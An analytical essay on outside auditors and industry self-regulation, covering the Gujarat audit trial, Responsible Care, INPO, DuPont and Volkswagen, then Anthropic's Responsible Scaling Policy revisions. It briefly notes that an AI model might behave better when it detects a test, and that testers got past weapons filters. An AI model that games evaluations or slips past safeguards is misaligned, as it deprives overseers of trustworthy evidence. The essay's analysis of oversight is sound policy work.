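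On paper the system was strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could revoke their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more business, and one who reported bad news could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At the lower price, many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements. The regulator assumed that the reports were inaccurate and barely used them.

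Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, starting in 2009. They put 233 plants under a new system, chosen at random, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work and leave a small profit.
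3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all the pollutants, these auditors reported only about a third as many violations as the colleges found.

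Under the new system, auditors reported about six violations for every seven that the colleges found. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the plant wasn't paying. So the trial succeeded because the same firms told the truth more often once it no longer lost them business, not because honest auditors replaced crooked ones.

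The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system inflate the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

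The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when they found a plant at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave mainly the worst polluters a good reason to clean up.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four parts contributed, because they introduced them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the people checking the auditors began to collude with them.

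### Who should pay the auditors of AI developers

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system if the company they evaluate picks them, pays them and decides whether to invite them back. They may behave better, because there are few of them, their reputations matter, and many care about the subject. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with few auditors, but add that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight.

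In the earlier example of a light search, outside evaluators cut the chance of releasing a model with an undetected dangerous ability from 35 percent to 14 percent, but only if they reported everything they found. If they reported a third of it, as auditors did when Gujarat's plants paid them, the danger would go unreported in 28 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent if they reported six-sevenths. AI evaluators might do better or worse than pollution auditors, but a dishonest evaluator can waste most of the benefit of a good test.

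A regulator could copy the first two parts of the Gujarat system fairly easily. It could pay auditors from a central fund, financed by a levy on all developers, so that no company paid its own auditor, and it could choose who audited whom. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year, because few organisations can test a frontier model. An evaluator that hoped to sell a developer other services would still have a reason to please it, so the law would have to restrict such work. Assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's systems are at least as hard to learn.

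The repeat checks and the accuracy bonus are harder to copy. Wastewater has a true level of pollution, so two competent laboratories should get similar numbers. Two teams testing an AI model for hacking ability may use different methods, and the first can miss the ability without being dishonest. If the evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a second team, both might stick to standard tests and overlook the same danger. The second team could still check whether the first ran the tests it described, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the report left out any odd test runs.

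Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's utilities, and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. An honest report on a frontier model will achieve little if nobody can stop the release. But the six-week case looks more like a plant slightly over the limit than one at ten times the limit, since the odd test runs are worrying but don't prove much. Even if an AI regulator had the power to stop a release, if it kept its penalties for flagrant cases, as Gujarat's did, honest auditors might restrain the most reckless developers without changing how the others respond to a few odd results.

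## The record of other industries

Gujarat's regulator could at least shut down a plant. In the 1990s, American chemical companies tried to improve their own conduct through a club that did not punish its members. The government published figures on what each plant released, so researchers could check whether members kept their promises.

### Chemical companies that promised to do better

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a company could do little for its reputation by being careful if others were not. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles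 and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

The codes specified which procedures and staff companies had to have, but not how much pollution they had to cut. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each company could therefore largely decide how much membership would cost. Companies also graded their own progress. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

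King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They added up each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals, counting the most toxic up to 5,000 times as heavily as the least toxic, and compared the total with what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally release. The companies that joined already polluted more than comparable companies, and they improved more slowly after joining. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the difference in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

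The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

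Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that few companies joined or left during those years, and that joiners may have differed from other companies in ways that bias the comparison. They looked for plants whose owners had joined for reasons unrelated to the plant. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company. It may then join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member even though nothing else has changed there. In the final version of their study, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

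By contrast, the same pair found that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its workers, while a slow release of toxic chemicals mostly harms the neighbours. If so, Responsible Care helped companies do what was already in their interest.

From 2005 the association required outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King was hopeful about the reforms and reported early signs that members were generating less toxic waste. Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on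 emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

Outside auditors made a large difference in Gujarat, where they measured the pollution itself. Responsible Care's certifiers, who achieved little, checked that a company had a system for managing pollution, but a company can have an excellent system and modest goals. An AI evaluator who only confirms that a developer follows its own safety framework may achieve as little.

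### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The strongest case for self-policing comes from the American nuclear industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, before the presidential commission on the accident reported. The commission said that meeting the government's rules wasn't enough and that the industry should police higher standards of its own.

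According to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, INPO began with a budget of $11 million a year, or about $160,000 for each of the roughly 70 reactors then running. Utilities spent far more on fixing the problems it found. By 2011, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, INPO was inspecting 66 sites every two years, and each inspection took five or six weeks. Its teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who know from their own plants where managers cut corners.

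INPO can't fine anyone or close a reactor. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes INPO as relying on peer pressure and shared experience. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, and the chief executives learn each other's grades at a closed annual conference, where an executive with a bad grade has to face the people whose businesses he is endangering. Some utilities resisted for the first five years, according to a presentation by the former nuclear executive Michael Wallace, but a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority. If a plant ignores its findings, INPO can take them to the company's board. It did so in 1988 over Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the utility's chief executive left.

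The reports are confidential. This probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also leaves the public less informed. GAO found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, withheld about 12 public safety notices over two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

Money strengthens the peer pressure. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium, and Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger and critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that the utilities realised after Three Mile Island that they insured each other. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. In 1979, though, an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, so the fear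 that another accident would close the whole industry was probably a stronger motive.

The NRC has the legal power that INPO lacks. It licenses every reactor, inspects them itself and can order a shutdown. Its inspectors read INPO's reports at the plant, although they may not use them as a basis for regulatory action. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. They quote Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that defies its peers knows that the NRC may intervene.

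American reactors produced about 56 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor each year to less than one. Nobody can say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every utility joined, which left none for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time. Most of the improvement also paid for itself, since a reactor earns money only while it runs. INPO is therefore better evidence that peers can make companies pursue their long-term interest than that peers can make companies sacrifice it.

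Some critics thought the regulator, the NRC, was weaker than INPO, the industry's own body. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) complained that the NRC had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that campaigners compared the NRC's findings with what they said were leaked INPO reports, which listed more problems. The NRC replied that INPO looks at more than safety.

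Both bodies failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant's owner to shut down the reactor by 31 December and look for cracks. The owner bargained for a later date, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a liner less than half an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The plant then stayed closed for two years, which cost its owner around $600 million.

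### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer with about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the evidence and lobbied against regulation. But in 1975 it publicly promised to stop production if credible science showed that CFCs threatened health. It started looking for substitutes, then largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

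DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999. In early March 1988 DuPont's chief executive turned down three senators who asked him to honour the 1975 promise. Later that month, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, which the treaty didn't yet require.

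The science explains the timing of the second step well. Between the letter to the senators and the announcement, a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the likely cause of the hole over Antarctica. The science explains the first step less well, because in 1986 scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole.

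Another explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and the patents had expired long ago. The replacements would sell for several times the price, and few companies had the research staff to develop them. But DuPont had no finished substitute in 1986 and had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing one. Many customers also switched to products it didn't sell, such as water-based cleaners for circuit boards. The profit was therefore uncertain, though DuPont was risking a small part of its business.

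The gamble made sense only if the law bound every producer. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but nobody would buy them while cheap CFCs were legal. American producers also feared being regulated alone. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most of Europe hadn't, and an environmental group was suing to force further American rules. A treaty would restrain DuPont's foreign rivals too, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

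These explanations fit together. The science made regulation likely, and the prospect of regulation made substitutes worth developing. DuPont had known about the danger and had a promise on record for more than a decade before it acted. Its conscience may have affected how quickly it moved in 1988, but by then it had little to give up, and it is hard to believe it would have stopped alone in 1980.

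Governments later strengthened the treaty to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996. They also paid part of developing countries' costs of complying, through a fund that has given them about $4 billion. The world has since eliminated roughly 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the planet by about 2040. Cheating is hard to hide, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and others then traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

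### How Volkswagen beat the emissions test

American and European law limited how much nitrogen oxide, a gas that damages the lungs, Volkswagen's new diesel cars could emit, and both banned software that turned the pollution controls down outside emissions tests. To meet the American limit properly, Volkswagen would have had to use more expensive equipment or accept worse performance.

From 2008, Volkswagen sold cars with banned software. Regulators tested the cars' emissions in a laboratory, on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The software detected these tests from clues such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and then switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as American rules allowed. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States.

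Volkswagen's cheating took about seven years to be exposed, and regulators weren't the first to detect it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on ordinary roads, partly hoping to show Europeans how clean American models were. Their results, published in 2014, led regulators to question Volkswagen. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve the problem. The threat of fines hadn't made it confess, but it did so in September 2015 because regulators refused to approve its next year's models.

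By 2020 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. Suppose cheating was worth €500 a car in cheaper equipment and extra sales, or €5.5 billion in total. A €30 billion penalty would then satisfy the expected-penalty condition if the chance of paying it were above about 18 percent. So either Volkswagen's managers thought they were less likely than that to get caught, or they expected a much smaller penalty, or nobody made the calculation.

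Volkswagen had reason to expect a smaller penalty. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled American charges over similar software for a combined $1 billion or so, including $83 million in civil penalties. If Volkswagen expected to pay $1 billion, cheating would have been profitable even if the company was certain to be caught.

The Volkswagen case suggests that the chance of detecting fraud depends heavily on the kind of test. We can't estimate the general chance from one exposed fraud, because nobody counts the frauds that stay hidden. A company that knows the test in advance may face almost no risk of being caught, however often regulators repeat it. Testing a few cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment was enough to expose Volkswagen's fraud. European Commission scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but no authority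 followed this up in time. European carmakers could also choose and pay the firms that tested their cars, much as Gujarat's plants did.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

| Case | Could outsiders see a breach? | Number of firms | Did one firm's failure hurt the rest? | Threat of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Partly, from emissions that plants reported themselves | 130 to 160 in the programme | Yes, after Bhopal | Weak for breaking the codes |
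| INPO | Yes, during long inspections by experts | 26 utilities by 2011 | Yes, it could have closed the industry | Strong, since the NRC could shut a plant |
| CFCs | Yes, from air samples | Five American producers, and others abroad | Not much, since the product itself was the problem | Strong from about 1986 |
| Volkswagen | Not in the laboratory, but easily on the road | A few dozen large carmakers | Partly, as buyers turned away from diesel | Strong on paper |
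| Frontier AI | Partly, after release | A handful | Probably, after a serious accident | Uncertain |

AI developers clearly meet one condition, because there are even fewer of them than nuclear utilities. Their chief executives know each other, and it would be easy to arrange a closed meeting where each heard the others' safety grades.

AI developers are harder to monitor than nuclear operators, because outsiders who test a model after its release can't see how hard the developer looked for dangers beforehand. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, and unlike Volkswagen's software, it could do this without any engineer intending it. Regulators would therefore need to study models in ordinary use without warning the company, the equivalent of a road test.

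They also have to measure the right danger. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) recounts that BP boasted of cutting injuries and spills by about 75 percent in a decade. The company tracked and rewarded the prevention of ordinary workplace injuries but focused much less on explosions, such as the one that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005. An AI developer could similarly report fewer rude or false answers every year while learning little about whether its models can break into hospital computer systems.

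AI developers share an interest in preventing an accident that would frighten away everyone's customers or provoke harsh laws. But a shared reputation protects careless firms, since they benefit from the good name of the others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists two of the main obstacles to self-regulation as free riding and the tendency of poor performers to join in order to hide their records. Responsible Care had both problems, and INPO avoided them mainly by inspecting and grading every member.

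AI developers differ from the nuclear industry most in their race to build more capable systems. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly at state-approved prices. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but no customers, and it could share safety lessons without helping a rival. Since about 2000, the owners of many American reactors have sold power in competitive markets, and safety doesn't seem to have suffered, so competition alone may not make an industry less safe. But these owners all sell identical electricity, and none can win a lasting lead by skipping a repair. AI developers think they can gain such a lead by releasing first.

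Mutual insurance would only partly offset this. Suppose six developers had to split the cost of any accident at one of them equally, up to a total of $60 billion. If one skips its tests and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that reaches that limit, each of the others expects to lose $10 million, which is enough to make them pay for inspectors. But the developer that skipped the tests also expects to lose only $10 million, and it can take $600 million of business from its rivals in six weeks. The pool would have to charge careless members much more, as nuclear insurers do, and someone would have to judge who was careless.

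The Deepwater Horizon commission looked to INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The Oil & Gas Journal expressed interest but saw obstacles, including varied technology, trade secrets and competition law. AI developers have the same three problems. Competition law matters here because rivals that set standards together can also agree to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

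An AI version of INPO would also need a regulator behind it that can stop a release. The commission concluded that the offshore industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone couldn't do everything. How seriously AI developers take the threat of law depends on the country, and the White House accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. If no authority can stop a release, an AI inspectorate could still embarrass a careless developer in front of its peers, but the developer might accept that in return for the lead.

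## AI developers' promises to pause and their revision

Embarrassment was also the main penalty for breaking the AI industry's best-known promise of restraint. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, which is a developer's public account of the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it will then apply. The company promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. No law required this and no outsider could enforce it, so what happened to the promise is good evidence of how a unilateral commitment holds up when companies compete.

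### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its models at the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models, such as one that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic said that if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to apply the matching safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Mowshowitz quotes this commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

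Anthropic also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A company that sets limits before it knows what they will cost can't easily tailor them to a model it already wants to sell. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

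Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research institute GovAI, traces how they grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the American government to act. Anthropic could also rewrite the whole policy with its board's approval. Otherwise, the default was to pause.

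### The missing definition of ASL-4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete reported that the company had not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did describe the abilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards. But that policy didn't include the detailed tests Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to give early warning of those abilities.

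Outsiders could easily have missed the change. In the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic dates the decision to 31 March 2025, not October 2024, and explains that defining each level in advance "would add unnecessary complexity". On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that dangerous misuse at this level was more likely to come from users tricking the model than from a stolen copy. The company may well be right, but it relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

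The same release is the best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the danger, though it hadn't established that the model needed them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on this one, describes the effort in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Teams across the company had to build filters for questions about weapons, run them cheaply, placate customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure partners offering the model used the same filters. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to trick if the policy hadn't existed.

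People disagree about how much this achieved. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed that anyone could get past any model's safeguards in about ten hours. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which these filters weren't meant to cover. A tester who got past the biological filters said it took around 40 hours, and the company then fixed the weakness.

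### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its general promise to pause. The new version lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its ASL-3 safeguards and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which at the highest levels of danger includes security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

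An appendix about competitors still contains a narrower promise to delay. The appendix does not cover the situation in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
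| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing beyond its unilateral list | No |

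In version 3.0, a model was "highly capable", for practical purposes, if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic changed the test in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to be doubling the speed of AI progress. Anthropic also repeated that it couldn't follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

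Nothing in the appendix of version 3.0 would require a developer with a few odd test runs to wait six weeks. The developer's model probably isn't "highly capable" in this sense. Even if it were, the promises to delay apply mainly when delay would hurt the company relatively little, because it is far enough ahead to stay first or because its rivals are being careful too. They don't cover a close race against a careless rival, where waiting would hurt the company most. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information.

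Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters mainly when developers can't see what the others are doing, because Anthropic would have waited under the old rule but will go ahead under the new one. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

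### Karnofsky's reasons for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite after pushing for it for about a year. One of his reasons, which is also Anthropic's official one, is that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". (Whether a company is excused for going ahead because others would do so anyway is the ethical question of replaceability.) Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a lone pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", and he concludes that the industry isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

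He offers too little support for that conclusion, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also takes advantage of a rival that holds back. The industry would differ from a prisoner's dilemma if some company refused to slow down even when everyone else agreed to. Karnofsky seems to believe that at least one would refuse, though he names none. If he is right, promises between developers won't be enough, and only a penalty will restrain that company.

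A lone pause might still help by alarming governments. Karnofsky doubts it, because of what he calls the grey zone, a long period in which a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Opus 4 fell into this zone. More than nine months after adding the safeguards, and after a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused at such a point to look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals to find it easier to raise money. He can imagine circumstances that would justify a lone pause, but he doesn't trust himself to write them into a rule in advance. Williams and Freund are more hopeful. They think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act.

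Karnofsky also argues that fixed promises distorted Anthropic's work. The next set of safeguards would have had to stop state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought that models requiring these safeguards might well arrive within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except by stopping, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the models arrived later. He worries that the earlier focus on preventing model theft had already taken effort from duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. He would rather set ambitious but achievable goals and get as much safety as possible "per unit of business pain".

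This is a good argument against impossible targets, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have replaced the impossible promise with a smaller, binding one. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum budget for Anthropic's safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Either would cost little compared with a pause.

His remaining reason is that political support for strict AI rules has fallen well short of what he hoped for. In 2023, when public interest in such rules was near its peak, Karnofsky hoped that governments would build on companies' policies and bind everyone. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union did draw on the companies' frameworks, but he sees little sign that they will require ambitious safeguards or a pause. Without such a law, Anthropic alone would have faced the disadvantages of keeping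 its promise.

But a company that takes part in politics can't treat political support as outside its control. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic have campaigned harder for it. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint more sharply, and says that Anthropic's leaders rarely described the situation with proper urgency. Karnofsky accepts that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and hopes regulators will draw that lesson from the new policy. Amodei called for enforceable standards in November 2026, after this criticism.

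### The reason not to declare a danger

Under the old policy, Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because such a declaration would require it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. The public might therefore get a misleading picture of the risk.

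In the earlier example of a light search, the developer saved money by not looking hard for a dangerous ability. Here the staff may have looked as hard as they could, but financial pressure can affect how they interpret the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence is evenly balanced and that declaring the threshold crossed would cost the company $20 billion, while declaring it uncrossed would cost nothing. Without lying, a manager could ask for one more test whenever the results suggest the threshold has been crossed, and accept them whenever they suggest it hasn't. More demanding safeguards make this temptation stronger, so a very demanding promise can end up hiding the danger it was meant to catch.

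Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Mowshowitz thinks that by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it was mostly relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to its own people.

Version 3.0 weakens the incentive by removing most of the consequences. Anthropic can now report that a model is dangerous without having to stop, so honest reporting is easier but matters less. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account. Williams and Freund expect such a report to attract much less attention than a pause.

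The company could instead let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more violations when the plants no longer chose or paid them. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only for highly capable models, and only when Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, so in most cases Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it. The reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic still selects them.

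Karnofsky replies that few organisations are both qualified and independent enough. An unreasonable reviewer could also do a lot of harm, because the company couldn't respond in public without revealing secrets. He says Anthropic is already arranging reviews before it has to. His worry about reviewers is fair, but his account of the pressure inside the company is one of the strongest arguments for having them. A reviewer who loses nothing by declaring a danger can report it honestly even when the report has heavy consequences.

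### Whether it was ever a commitment

The best-known critics object to how Anthropic's staff described the old policy for two years, but they don't ask the company to return to it. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting this in advance. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. When someone complained that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger now says he was describing the text, not predicting whether Anthropic would change it.

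Habryka answers with an analogy to a website operator who tells a worried user that the site has committed never to share private messages. A week later, the operator uses a clause that allows changes to the privacy policy and sends the messages to strangers. The operator could say that the earlier statement accurately described the policy at the time, but the user would still feel cheated.

Other people had relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic and its staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment and concedes that he and others showed "pretty poor judgement" in making it sound more ironclad than it was. He rejects the charge about regulation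 because he thinks the policies were meant to make binding rules more likely by showing that such rules could work.

Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for the misleading impression. He says that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that his own writing had long mentioned exceptions for careless rivals. Habryka confirms that Karnofsky had been consistent about this. Karnofsky also responds to the charge that a promise isn't a commitment if its maker can rewrite it. He says the rewrite took a year of hard work, so Anthropic couldn't simply change the policy at any time. He wants revisions to meet some resistance, but thinks people should judge each change on its merits and not assume that loosening a promise is bad.

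That last reply concedes too much. A promise is useful mainly because it still holds when the person who made it would rather do something else. If Anthropic may drop a promise whenever it thinks that would be better, outsiders have to trust its judgement, which the promise was supposed to make unnecessary. Mowshowitz notes that people's anger was the enforcement mechanism, so Karnofsky can't treat it as a sign that they misunderstood the policy.

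The mechanism was also too weak, because the expected penalty for breaking the promise was too small to make a long pause the profitable choice. Keeping the promise might have meant stopping for a year or more, which would have been very costly for Anthropic because it earns most of its money from its newest models. Breaking it brought bad headlines and reduced trust in the company among people who follow AI safety closely. Customers don't seem to have minded much, since Anthropic earned more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year.

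### OpenAI's clause and the record of other promises

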